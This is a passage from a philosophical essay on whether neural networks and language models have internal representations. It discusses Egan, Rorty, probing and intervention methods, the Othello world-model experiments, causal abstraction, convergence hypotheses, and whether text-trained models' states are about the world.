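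Orlandi's remaining objection is that Egan doesn't explain why descriptions in terms of content work so well. Egan compares them to measurement. We use numbers to describe how hot a stove is, and the numbers work because temperatures have an order, not because the stove represents 200. This is a good answer for mathematical content but a less satisfying one for a rat's map. A scientist can choose between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but she can't pair the states of the map with whatever places she likes. Only certain pairings let her predict where the rat will search and when it will go hungry. Egan can say that those pairings reflect correlations and causes in the rat's environment. A realist will answer that she uses "representation" to mean a relation between inner states and places that explains success and failure.

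Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, question the other half of Egan's view, pointing out that vehicles are hard to find. An experimenter looks for a signal that varies with something she controls, such as the start of a cue, and provisionally assumes that the signal represents it. Later results may convince her that the timing of the signals matters rather than their rate, or that the vehicle is a whole circuit rather than a cell. At every stage she relies on an assumption about content to decide what the vehicle is. Mace and Roskies conclude that Egan can't treat the vehicle as part of the theory and the content as commentary on it. They expect her position to turn into either realism about both or the view that both depend on our purposes.

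Egan could reply that scientists often need an assumption to make a discovery and can drop it afterward. In answer to a reader's comment, she accepted that theorists start from abilities they describe in terms of content, such as seeing where an object is, but denied that the finished explanation must mention content. Mace and Roskies allow that a complete theory might describe a piece of brain tissue in purely causal terms. Their objection is therefore stronger as an account of how neuroscientists work than as an argument about what brains contain.

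Egan and Rorty both deny that a special relation between mind and world explains what people and animals do, and both let psychologists talk of content wherever it is useful. But Egan thinks a computational theory describes how a brain is really organized, whereas talk of content only helps us use the theory. Rorty would have rejected that contrast, because he thought no vocabulary is closer to reality than another. He would have regarded "vehicle" and "computation" as further useful words. If Mace and Roskies are right that either vehicles and content are both real or neither is, someone attracted to Egan's view has to move toward Rorty or accept that some states really do have content.

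## How researchers test neural networks for representations

Neuroscientists can record only a small fraction of a brain's cells, and they can rarely change one signal without disturbing others. Researchers who study artificial neural networks can read every number a network computes, change any of them, and rerun the network on the same input. This makes it much easier to find out what an internal state does, though not necessarily what it represents.

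A network is made of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by *weights*, combines the results, and passes a new list of numbers to the next layer. The list that a layer computes for a given input is its *activation*. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them gradually to reduce the network's errors on some task. A language model is first trained to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a text, as Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*.

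Landau and Keren explain that people in machine learning usually call something inside a model a representation if it encodes data in a form the model can use. Many researchers use the word even more loosely, for any activation between input and output. An engineer can therefore speak of a layer's representation of a photograph without implying that the layer could be wrong about it. In the stronger philosophical sense, a state represents something only if there is a condition under which it would be accurate. Landau and Keren object to the engineering sense only when someone uses it to support a conclusion about what a model represents in the philosophical sense.

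The word "feature" is also ambiguous. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use it both for a part of the network, such as a single unit, and for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. The part of the network is a vehicle and the property is its content, so identifying one does not establish what the other is.

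### Reading an activation and changing it

Suppose a small network reads county notices about bridges and recommends either driving or taking the ferry. One layer's activation consists of two numbers, which are (5, 2) for a notice that a bridge is open and (1, 4) for a notice that it is closed.

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to read some property from a network's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results. With the weights (2, −1), it gives

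2 × 5 − 1 × 2 = 8 for the open bridge

2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2 for the closed one.

If we take a positive result to mean "open", the probe is right both times. In practice, researchers train a probe on thousands of examples and test it on others.

The probe is separate from the network, which does its own calculation with the same two numbers. Suppose the next layer subtracts the second number from the first, and the network recommends driving if the answer is positive. The result is 3 for the open bridge and −3 for the closed one. To make an *intervention*, a researcher runs the network on the notice about the closed bridge and adds (4, −2), twice the probe's weights, to the activation. This changes (1, 4) to (5, 2). The next layer now computes 3, so the network recommends driving to a closed bridge.

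A second network might have the same first layer but estimate how many lines a notice has. Its next layer adds the first number to twice the second, which gives 9 for both notices. The probe works just as well on this network because the activations are the same. But when the researcher adds (4, −2) to the activation, the answer is still 9, so the network doesn't use the information about the bridge that the activation contains.

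A probe's success may also depend partly on what the probe itself can compute. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that the result depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the network. If an activation preserved the whole text of a notice, a powerful enough probe could itself learn to interpret the text.

Researchers have combined probes with interventions on language models too. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. A probe can show that the activations carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural. Millière and Buckner describe a 2022 experiment in which Karim Lasri and colleagues erased this information and found that the model got worse at choosing the verb. That is good evidence that the model had been using this information.

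Skipping the intervention can lead to exaggerated claims. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and called their paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such probes generalized poorly to new kinds of statements. They also argued that a state isn't a belief unless the system uses it. According to Williams and colleagues, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark responded by building better sets of statements and using interventions to test whether the states affected the model's output.

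### A network trained on Othello

The best-known experiments of this kind used the board game Othello, because researchers can always check what is on the board. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues asked whether a network that only predicts sequences learns anything about the process that produces them. Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. To work out which moves are legal, a player has to know the current color of each disc, which may have changed several times since someone placed it.

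Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was the list of moves, with one symbol for each of the 60 squares that are empty at the start. The data did not describe the board or the colors of the discs. The network's first choice of move was illegal 93 percent of the time before training and 0.01 percent afterward. When the researchers removed every game with a certain opening move from the training data, about a quarter of all possible games, the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02 percent, so the network had not just memorized games.

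They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20 percent of the squares, not much better than their 27 percent error rate on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer did far better, with an error rate as low as 1.7 percent. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong about 26 percent of the squares, so it was not simply reconstructing the game by itself.

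To intervene, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed the color of a single disc. If the network used this information, its predictions should fit the altered board. Across 1,000 test positions, it averaged 0.12 mistakes per position, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out. The average would have been 2.68 if the intervention had done nothing. On another 1,000 altered boards that no legal game could reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The network can't have memorized the right moves for those boards, because they could not have occurred in its training.

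Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probes had failed. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. Suppose some number in the activation is 1 for the mover's own disc and −1 for an opponent's. A black disc then produces 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A linear probe applies the same weight on every turn, so it can't read "black" from that number, but it can easily read "mine" or "yours". When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to do this, accuracy rose from about 75 percent to 99.6 percent.

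This made the interventions much simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", the researchers added a single list of numbers to the activation at each layer, as in the example of the bridge. The average number of mistakes was 0.10 for these changes and 0.02 when they erased a disc from the board.

The network seems to combine information about the board with simpler rules. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, an early layer often identified the legal moves correctly before any layer represented the whole board correctly. When most squares are full, nearly every empty one may be a legal move, so a shortcut could predict the moves. Yet altering the network's representation of the board in these late positions still changed the predictions correctly, with an average of 0.11 mistakes.

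### Harding's three conditions

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) proposed a way to decide when such results show that a network represents something. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, she gives three conditions under which a pattern of activations represents a property:

- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the network uses that information to perform its task.
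- *Misrepresentation*: an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

Harding tests for information with probes. Let *Z* be the property, *h* the activation, and *L* the probe's average loss, a measure of how far its probabilities are from the right answers. The loss can't be smaller than the uncertainty about *Z* that remains for someone who knows *h*, so

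*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*) ≥ *H*(*Z*) − *L*.

If half of all bridges are open, *H*(*Z*) is one bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.1 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits about whether a bridge is open. We can conclude much less from a high loss, because the activations may carry the information in a form that the probe can't read.

To test for use, Harding would remove the information while leaving the activation otherwise unchanged, and see whether the network does worse. This is hard because one activation carries information about many properties. To complete "The man with the children ___ at us" with "waves" rather than "wave", a model may need both the number of each noun (singular or plural) and the grammatical structure that connects the nouns to the verb. An intervention meant to erase the information about number might also damage the information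 about structure. The model would then fail even if it had never used the information about number.

Misrepresentation is supposed to explain a network's failures. Harding imagines a language model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. On her account, this means the activation for "waltzes" leads later layers to process it as they would a verb. Researchers could test this explanation by correcting that activation and checking whether the model then classifies the sentence as grammatical.

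The Othello network clearly satisfies the information condition. There is also strong evidence that it uses the information, even though Li and colleagues altered the information about a disc instead of removing it. If they had merely damaged the activation, the network's predictions would probably have become generally worse. Instead, it predicted the moves that are legal on the altered board.

The interventions also produced something like misrepresentation. After one of them, the activations encode a black disc where the game has a white one, and the network's moves suit the encoded board instead of the actual one. The experimenters caused that error, so the network's own mistakes would be better evidence. A version that Li and colleagues trained on human championship games chose an illegal move about 5 percent of the time. If most of those moves would have been legal on the board that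 the probe decodes from the activations, misrepresentation would explain the mistakes, much as an error in a rat's map explains where it searches for food.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) proposes conditions much like Harding's for information and use, but omits the misrepresentation condition on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything on their own. The condition may also exclude less than Harding hopes. The firing pin of a gun carries information about the trigger, and the gun uses that information. If someone pushes the pin by hand, the gun fires as though the trigger had been pulled, which seems to count as misrepresentation.

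A better reason to distinguish the Othello network from a gun is that the network combines its states for different squares to predict legal moves. Whether a move is legal depends on a whole line of discs, and changing the network's state for one disc changes its predictions only for the moves that depend on that disc, even when the resulting board could not occur in a game. Describing all this as multiplication and addition, without mentioning Othello, wouldn't explain why the moves fit the board, just as listing the movements of a rudder in a groove wouldn't explain why a car's turns fit the track. By Ramsey's standard, then, there is a fairly good case that the network represents the board, or at least something with the same structure.

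### Whether good predictions require a good model

A network can use information about a board without having learned the game the way a person would. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by examining how networks learn something new. A physicist who understands gravity can apply it to a new problem after seeing very few examples. A network that has learned the laws behind its data should likewise use them to generalize from a small amount of further training.

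Their main example was planetary motion. They simulated 10 million sequences of positions of planets and their suns, using Newton's laws, and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the next position. It did so almost perfectly. On orbits it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is

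*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

The network predicted forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues took its predictions for five samples of simulated solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fit each sample. The program found five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). The same program recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that was given the true masses, velocities and positions.

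The test may be somewhat unfair, because the orbits may not have contained enough information about the masses. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, though the force on it does. But a lack of information about mass can't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance, since every orbit in the data showed how a planet speeds up as it approaches its sun.

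Kepler, too, predicted orbits very accurately without knowing the law of gravity. He still knew something about the solar system, namely that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that the network encodes the planets' positions, or the shape of an orbit, and lacks only the quantities that connect orbits with forces.

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks on Othello. They randomly labeled each board position 0 or 1, trained the networks further on a small number of labeled games, and examined the labels the networks gave to other games. Two games can reach the same board by different moves. A network that relies on the board should give them the same label, and should usually give different boards unrelated labels. After training on Othello, a network of the type that Li and colleagues used scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike,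 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An untrained network scored 0.71. The trained network was worse at keeping different boards apart, scoring 0.62 compared with 0.84. Training made four other types of network better at treating the same board alike but worse at telling different boards apart.

The networks' mistakes suggest why. When Vafa and colleagues trained one of them to report the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but reported a board with the same legal moves as the real one. Two different boards can allow the same moves, and training a network only to predict legal moves does little to make it distinguish them. As with the frog that snaps at pellets, the content of the network's states is open to question. One could say that they represent the board inaccurately or that they represent the available moves accurately.

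Yuan and Søgaard (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, which are much larger than Li's network. They reported up to 99 percent accuracy in matching the models' internal states to the board without supervision, and found that different models had learned very similar board features.

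These results conflict less than they seem to. Yuan and Søgaard, like Nanda and colleagues, examined what information a network's activations carry while it plays. Vafa and colleagues examined what a network relies on when it learns another task. Further training changes its weights, so it might not use information that a probe could have read beforehand. Similarly, a driver may know her route well enough to notice a missing sign, yet be unable to draw a map of the town. She has some representation of the route, but her driving doesn't show that she could find her way to any destination. Likewise, when interventions succeed on a network's usual task, they support only a limited claim about what it has learned.

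Researchers use small networks and artificial worlds for such tests because they need to know the right answer. Vafa's results show that nearly perfect prediction is not enough to establish that a network has found the laws behind its data. The best language models of 2026 are far more capable than a network trained only on orbits, so the results don't show what those models have learned about physics.

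### Mappings that are too flexible

The Othello experiments depend on a mapping from activations to squares. If we can choose any mapping, we can match any three pebbles to three places along a corridor, and a match between activations and squares could be just as meaningless. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that interventions do not remove this danger if the mapping can be as complicated as we like. Many researchers had thought that interventions did, because a mapping that lets them control a network's output seemed unlikely to be imaginary.

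In *causal abstraction*, researchers try to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm. Suppose a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi, in that order, and ends with "Kristi gave a mango to". The next word should be "Juana". An algorithm for this task might record in one variable whether the giver was named first or second, then output the other name. To test whether a network works this way, researchers look for a part of its activation that corresponds to the variable. They replace that part with its value from a sentence in which the person named first is the giver. If the network now outputs "Kristi", it has done what the algorithm would do.

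Sutter and colleagues tried this test on several language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 31 million to 410 million weights. When they allowed a flexible enough mapping, the test succeeded essentially 100 percent of the time, even on untrained models with random weights. It also worked, though less well, on fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which can't do the task at all.

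Their proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for any given output, each layer has some activation that would produce it. Under these conditions, a mapping can use the activation to identify the input sentence, work out what the algorithm would answer after the change, and choose a new activation that makes the network give that answer. The mapping therefore carries out the algorithm, while the network only gives each input a distinct activation and turns the new activation into an output.

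An obvious response is to allow only simple mappings, such as linear ones, as many researchers already do because they think networks encode most information linearly. But a linear mapping would miss any information the network encodes in a more complicated way. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because causal abstraction by itself gives no principle for deciding how complicated a mapping may be.

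Harding uses probes as stand-ins for the ways a network's later layers could read an activation. This suggests that a mapping is a bad guide to what the network uses if it can do things the later layers can't. The principle won't always set an exact limit on the mapping, because nobody knows in detail how the later layers of a large model read activations. But it does explain what is wrong with the serial numbers, because nothing in an untrained network looks up sentences.

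The objection is serious for any study that uses a flexible mapping without also trying it on an untrained network. It is much weaker against the work on Othello, because Li and colleagues tried their flexible probe on an untrained network, where it failed, and Nanda and colleagues later replaced it with a linear one. Sutter and colleagues' own results also show that training makes a difference. As the largest model they tested learned the task, progressively simpler mappings were enough, and by the end even a linear one scored almost perfectly. Researchers get better evidence by comparing how simple a mapping can be in trained and untrained networks than by showing that some mapping works.

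### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Other researchers compare networks with one another instead of with a board. Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as models get larger and better, their activations become more alike, even when one model has learned from images and another from text. They proposed that the models converge because they all learn about the same underlying reality. They named the hypothesis after Plato, who thought the things we see are like shadows of a more fundamental world.

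To compare an image model with a text model, researchers need pictures that have captions. They give the pictures to one model and the captions to the other. For each picture, they find the *k* other pictures whose activations are closest to its own, and do the same for its caption. If *A* is the set of neighbors in the image model and *B* the set in the text model, the score for that picture is

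(number of items in both *A* and *B*) / *k*,

and the overall score is the average. Suppose *k* is 2, and that the nearest neighbors of a bridge are a river and a road in the image model but a river and a ferry in the text model. They share one neighbor out of two, so the score is 0.5.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures and compared each picture's 10 nearest neighbors (*k* = 10) across models. Two unrelated models would share about one neighbor in a hundred by chance, for a score of 0.01. The scores between language and vision models rose to about 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbors out of ten. This is far above chance but still far from full agreement, and Huh and colleagues left open how to interpret it.

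The result also depends on the measure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the score counts only which items are neighbors and ignores how far apart they are. Two models could get a perfect score even if every distance differed between them. Huh and colleagues also tried another common measure of similarity and found only "a very weak trend of alignment" (quoted in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, 2026).

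The result also depends on the number of pictures. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison with up to a million pictures and found that the tendency of better language models to agree more with image models weakened. Among 1,024 pictures, only a few may show water, so two models can agree about a bridge's neighbors just by grouping water scenes together, whereas among a million they would have to agree about which bridges look most alike.

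Fabian Gröger and colleagues raised a more general problem in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). According to Landau and Keren, Gröger's group proved that larger models have more chances to match by accident. Suppose a meaningless number has a one in a hundred chance of closely matching some property in a small set of examples. A model with 100 such numbers will have about one accidental match, while a model with 10,000 will have about a hundred. Bigger models could therefore look more alike without having learned anything in common. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this effect, much of the reported convergence disappeared. Some agreement about local structure remained, and they called the more modest view that models converge on local structure Aristotelian.

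Models could agree completely and still be inaccurate. Two thermometers from the same factory may always agree because both read two degrees too high. Language and image models learn from material that people chose to write, photograph and put online, and they could share whatever is misleading about it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes four claims: that models share a structure, that the shared structure is growing, that it represents the world accurately, and that it represents the fundamental structure of reality. Comparing models gives direct evidence only about the first two.

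The claim about fundamental reality is close to one Rorty rejected, that our most successful description of the universe also represents it as it is in itself. Li and colleagues could check their network against an Othello board, but nobody can check a network against reality in itself. Landau and Keren recommend research more like the work on Othello, to examine what particular activations do for a model in a particular task and how they contribute to its successes and failures.

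## What a language model's internal states are about

When a language model processes the word "Tokyo", a probe can estimate the city's location from the model's activations. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) recounts how Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark showed this by training linear probes on two families of models, Llama-2 and Pythia. Some directions in the activations behaved like the axes of a map, even though the models had learned from text alone.

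The state that such a probe reads could be about Tokyo, or it could be about sentences that mention Tokyo, since the model has only ever processed text. It could also be about nothing until a researcher matches its numbers to places on a map.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a similar question about older AI programs. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more characters, so it seems the learner could never find out what any of them stands for. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this worry to language models in 2020, with the example of an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. The octopus learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in one islander's place. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has no way to connect the signal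 with a coconut.

It is easier to say what a model's words refer to than what its internal states are about. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a person can refer to something by name even if most of her beliefs about it are false, because a chain of earlier uses connects the name to its bearer. Millière and Buckner describe several philosophers who extend this idea to language models. Kripke thought each speaker must intend to refer to the same thing as the person she learned the name from, and a model may be unable to form that intention, but Jessica Pepp argues that mechanical repetition is enough. If so, "Tokyo" in a model's output refers to Tokyo. This doesn't show that anything inside the model represents the city, since the word on a photocopied postcard also refers to Tokyo even though nothing inside the copier represents it.

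### Learning about cities without seeing them

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that a model's internal states can be about the world even if it has learned only from text. Their title refers to the fact that language models compute with vectors, or lists of numbers, instead of symbols. The argument comes to roughly this:

1. A state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing, and if evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carries that information.
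2. People who live in the world wrote the text that a model learns from, so the model's states can carry information about the world.
3. Training a model to give accurate answers selects some of its states because they carry this information.
4. So some states of a model that has learned only from text are about the world.

The first premise is a version of teleosemantics, and it may count too many things as representations. When Coelho Mollo and Millière restated their argument on a philosophy blog, the reader Wojciech Kryszak asked how a language model differs from a simple industrial controller, since engineers also choose the controller's internal states because they guide successful behavior. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that a controller represents something, because they claim only that a model's states have content, not that the model has a mind or understands anything. Content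 may also explain more about a model's behavior than about a controller's. If a model's internal state represents Perth, Australia, as being in Scotland, where there is another Perth, that one error could explain wrong answers about the city's climate, time zone and distance from Sydney.

One objection to the second premise is that a model is connected to cities only through other people. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that many human thoughts depend on such connections too. Most people learned of enriched uranium from others who, like them, had never been near it, but their thoughts are still about uranium. Those people can, however, connect many other words, such as "metal" and "heavy", with things they have touched, which weakens the comparison. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a model's complete dependence on other people's words is a substantial difference.

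Williams adds that people often write about things that are absent, past or imaginary, so a word's occurrence is a poor sign that the thing is there. But the model's state only has to carry information about where Tokyo is, which writers report fairly consistently wherever they are. If Tokyo were in Australia, both the texts and the state would have been different. Williams's point would be a serious problem if the state had to indicate that Tokyo is nearby, as a rat's place cell indicates that the rat is at the door.

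The premise about training for accuracy seems the most doubtful. A chatbot first learns to predict text. Its developers then *fine-tune* it, often by asking people to compare pairs of answers and training the model to produce the kind they prefer. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, holds that fine-tuning adjusts a model's output without significantly changing its internal representations, and points out that earlier GPT models had similar abilities without fine-tuning. If he is right, the states that track cities existed before anyone trained the model for accuracy.

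Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that selection may preserve a state as well as create it, just as natural selection preserves hearts. But to say that fine-tuning preserved a state because it was informative, we have to show that fine-tuning would have changed the state if it had been misleading. If fine-tuning leaves nearly all states unchanged, a state's survival is no evidence of selection. Researchers could test this by rewarding a model for false answers about geography and checking whether its states for cities change, or only how later layers use them.

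One could also object that a model's history of selection is linked to the world only through the human raters. If the raters believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will favor "Sydney". This shows that raters' mistakes can get into a model, but not that the model's states are about the raters' opinions. A dog learning to find truffles gets a biscuit when its trainer recognizes a truffle, and a trainer who can't tell truffles from other fungi will train it badly. It would still be odd to conclude that a well-trained dog is tracking its trainer's opinions rather than truffles.

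If the argument succeeds, a model needs neither senses nor a body to represent the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière support this by imagining a device that records a person's sensations and movements over a lifetime. A network that learned to predict such recordings would connect the word "coffee" with the sight of a cup and the motion of lifting it. But it would still be predicting records of other people's interactions with the world, as a language model does. So adding a camera doesn't solve the problem, and neither does attaching a robot arm that only carries out the model's commands. Coelho Mollo and Millière see more promise in recent systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, because their training selects some internal states for helping a robot act successfully.

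They also suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough without fine-tuning, as with the network that learned Othello. Patrick Butlin has doubted that learning to predict the next word could give a state the function of tracking anything outside language. Whether it could give a state the function of tracking cities depends on how the model arrives at its predictions.

### A map of the world or a map of words

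The distances between a model's states for cities might match the distances between the cities themselves. Williams asks whether such a match could make the states represent the cities. He argues that a match isn't enough, because matching structures are too easy to find, and adds two conditions adapted from Shea. The model's processing must respond to the relations among its states, and the match between those relations and relations in the world must be the reason the model succeeds at its task.

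An experiment on capital cities by Jack Merullo and colleagues offers evidence on whether processing responds to such relations. Suppose a model's state for France is (2, 1) and its state for Paris is (2, 4). The step from France to Paris is then (0, 3). Adding the same step to a state of (5, 2) for Poland gives (5, 5), which might be the state for Warsaw. Merullo's group found that models added a particular vector when answering questions about capitals. When the researchers added the vector from the question about Poland to a state that would otherwise have led to the output "China", the model tended toward "Beijing" instead. The intervention had no effect in 37 percent of cases. Williams also admits that it takes some speculation to conclude from this result that the model compares the step from France to Paris with the step from Poland to Warsaw.

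It is harder to show that a match with the world explains a model's success. People often mention neighboring cities together, so a model that tracked only which names occur together would end up with something like a map anyway. To test which explanation is right, we need cases in which nearby cities are not the ones mentioned together most often. Havana is about 230 miles from Miami, and New York is about 1,100. Suppose that English texts nevertheless mention Miami much more often with New York than with Havana. If a model relies on a map of the world, adjusting its states to fit the real distances should improve its performance more than adjusting them to fit how often the names occur together. Williams proposes an experiment of this kind for capitals, since "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra".

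What counts as better performance depends on the model's task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still outputs "Warsaw" would then fail at naming the capital but succeed at predicting what people write. He holds that initial training gives a model only the task of predicting text. Fine-tuning can add the task of answering truthfully, because raters reject some answers for being false.

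Chen and colleagues came close to the experiment Williams wants. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, then shifted the activation for a city toward or away from the value that matched its real position. Shifting it away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while shifting it toward the right value helped only slightly. This is good evidence that the models used something the probe had found. But nobody had fine-tuned either model with human feedback, so by Williams's standard the experimenters should have measured how *probable* the answers were as text, not how often they were true. They also didn't compare the map of the world with a map based on word statistics. Both models are very weak by the standards of 2026, so the result is little evidence about current ones.

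Shea's example of a machine that looks for its charger suggests that the internal states of a model that only predicts text are about words rather than the world. The machine's register correlates with a voltage, but it represents the distance to the charger, because the voltage is useful only insofar as it varies with that distance. In the model, tracking where cities are seems to be useful only insofar as it helps to predict words.

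Williams describes a possible model for which this conclusion would be premature. To continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, the model might first work out the true answer and then change it to a likely mistake. A state in that model would help it predict the text by matching the world, even though the correct continuation is a false statement. Millière and Buckner warn against ruling out such mechanisms in advance. They use the term *redescription fallacy* for inferring that a model does nothing but predict words because its developers first trained it to do so. The same coordinates could therefore be about cities in one model and about words in another, and a probe would not reveal the difference.

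### What kind of representation it would be

Nina Poth and Annika Schuster doubt that "representation" means the same thing in AI as in cognitive science. In Sprevak and Fallon's summary of their view, AI's concept differs fundamentally in what it implies about content, error and use. If so, an engineer who calls an activation for "Tokyo" a representation has not shown that the model represents the city in the philosopher's sense.

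Some activations may still meet the stricter standard. Suppose a model answers that the North Sea is the nearest ocean to Perth, Australia. Researchers could apply Harding's test for misrepresentation by checking whether the answer is corrected when they shift the activation for "Perth" from a value associated with Scotland to one associated with Australia. Millière and Buckner point out that such a test presupposes a theory of what the activation is supposed to represent.

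Colin Klein, whose view Sprevak and Fallon also summarize, argues that language models can represent complex structures but that their internal formats are remarkably simple compared with ours. Map coordinates illustrate how a simple format could represent a complex structure. Each city needs only two numbers, but the coordinates of a thousand cities fix the distance and direction between all 499,500 pairs. A simple format can also limit what a system can do. Coordinates don't show whether there is a mountain range between two cities, so they aren't enough to plan a drive.

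Fintan Mallory thinks that models contain several kinds of representation. Their vehicles might be single units, patterns of activation, or regions in the space of possible activations, and their formats might be analogue, structural or symbolic. In the case of Tokyo, a number that rises steadily with longitude would be an analogue representation, like the height of the mercury in a thermometer. A region that contains the activations for all Japanese cities might work more like a label, and both could contribute to the same answer. If Mallory is right, failing to find a map in one part of a model doesn't show that the model lacks one.

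A model's states might also have contents that don't match human concepts, as Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest. One state might track a mixture of distance, shared language and trade that helps to predict text but has no name in English. A probe trained on latitude and longitude would detect only part of this content. It would then be inaccurate to say either that the state is about where cities are or that it is about sentences.

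### Inference and responsibility

Some philosophers would explain a model's use of language without asking what its states are about. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue that Brandom's inferentialism suits language models better than theories that define meaning by truth or reference. Sellars held that people infer "this is a fruit" from "this is an apple" without a hidden premise that all apples are fruits. Arai and Tsugawa think models learn such *material inferences* from patterns in text, since nobody builds rules of logic into them. Models learn "all bachelors are unmarried" and "brown cows are dangerous" in the same way, without separating truths of meaning from truths of fact, which fits Quine's view that no such separation exists. Arai and Tsugawa call this way of processing language antirepresentationalist and trace the position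 to Rorty.

This may be a good description of how models learn to draw inferences, but it is compatible with the claim that they contain maps. An inner map could explain why a model draws the right inferences. For example, if Lyon is south of Paris, then Paris is north of Lyon. A model with a number for each city's latitude can easily draw that kind of inference for any two cities.

Arai and Tsugawa also say that truth in language models is relative to their training data, and they propose a consensus theory of truth for models that relies partly on human feedback. On this theory, if Poland moved its capital but neither the training data nor the human feedback reflected the change, "Warsaw" would apparently remain the true answer, even though a diplomat who relied on it would go to the wrong city.

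Their account also differs from Brandom's more than the title suggests. Arai and Tsugawa concede that models trained only on text may fit *hyper-inferentialism*, which leaves out perception, but not Brandom's version, in which perception contributes to what words mean. Leaving out perception is harmless for a word like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences it allows, but it is less plausible for the names of cities. On a mirror-image earth, every distance between cities would be the same, and if its inhabitants used "east" for what we call west, the same inferences about cities would hold. Something besides inference must therefore make a model's states about Tokyo rather than its mirror image, and the obvious candidate is that people on this earth wrote the text it was trained on.

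*Do LLMs Speak?* (Leighton, 2026) takes a more cautious pragmatist position. When a model outputs "The capital of France is Paris", a user can infer that Paris is in France, and can challenge the answer and get a revised one. Leighton concludes that models are competent at what Price calls i-representation, which is having a place in a network of inferences. Leighton then divides Price's other category, e-representation, into physical tracking, as when a gauge tracks the fuel in a tank, and symbolic tracking, as when a sentence tracks the world through the people who use it. Theories of meaning disagree about whether people's use of a model's outputs is enough for those outputs to track the world symbolically.

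Many critics hold that words mean something only if a speaker intends to communicate by them. Leighton replies with the example of a note reading "It's raining", which someone scribbled without intending to tell anyone anything. A passerby can still learn about the weather from it. Maps don't have intentions either, but people can find them accurate or inaccurate. This is a reasonable answer to the suspicion that a model's *output* means nothing until someone interprets it. It doesn't extend easily to activations, because hardly anyone except researchers reads them. If activations are about cities, that must be because of what they do inside the model and how they came to do it.

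Leighton also distinguishes being sensitive to norms from being responsible to them. A model is sensitive to norms because it adjusts its output when someone corrects it, but it can't take on a commitment or answer for one. If a travel agent names the wrong airport and a traveler misses her flight, she can hold the agent to account. If a model made the same mistake, she would have to turn to the company that built or deployed it. Leighton warns that treating models as responsible speakers could help such companies avoid answering for harm. By Brandom's standard the model lacks something basic, because he holds that making a claim *is* taking on a commitment.

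### Whether language describes reality

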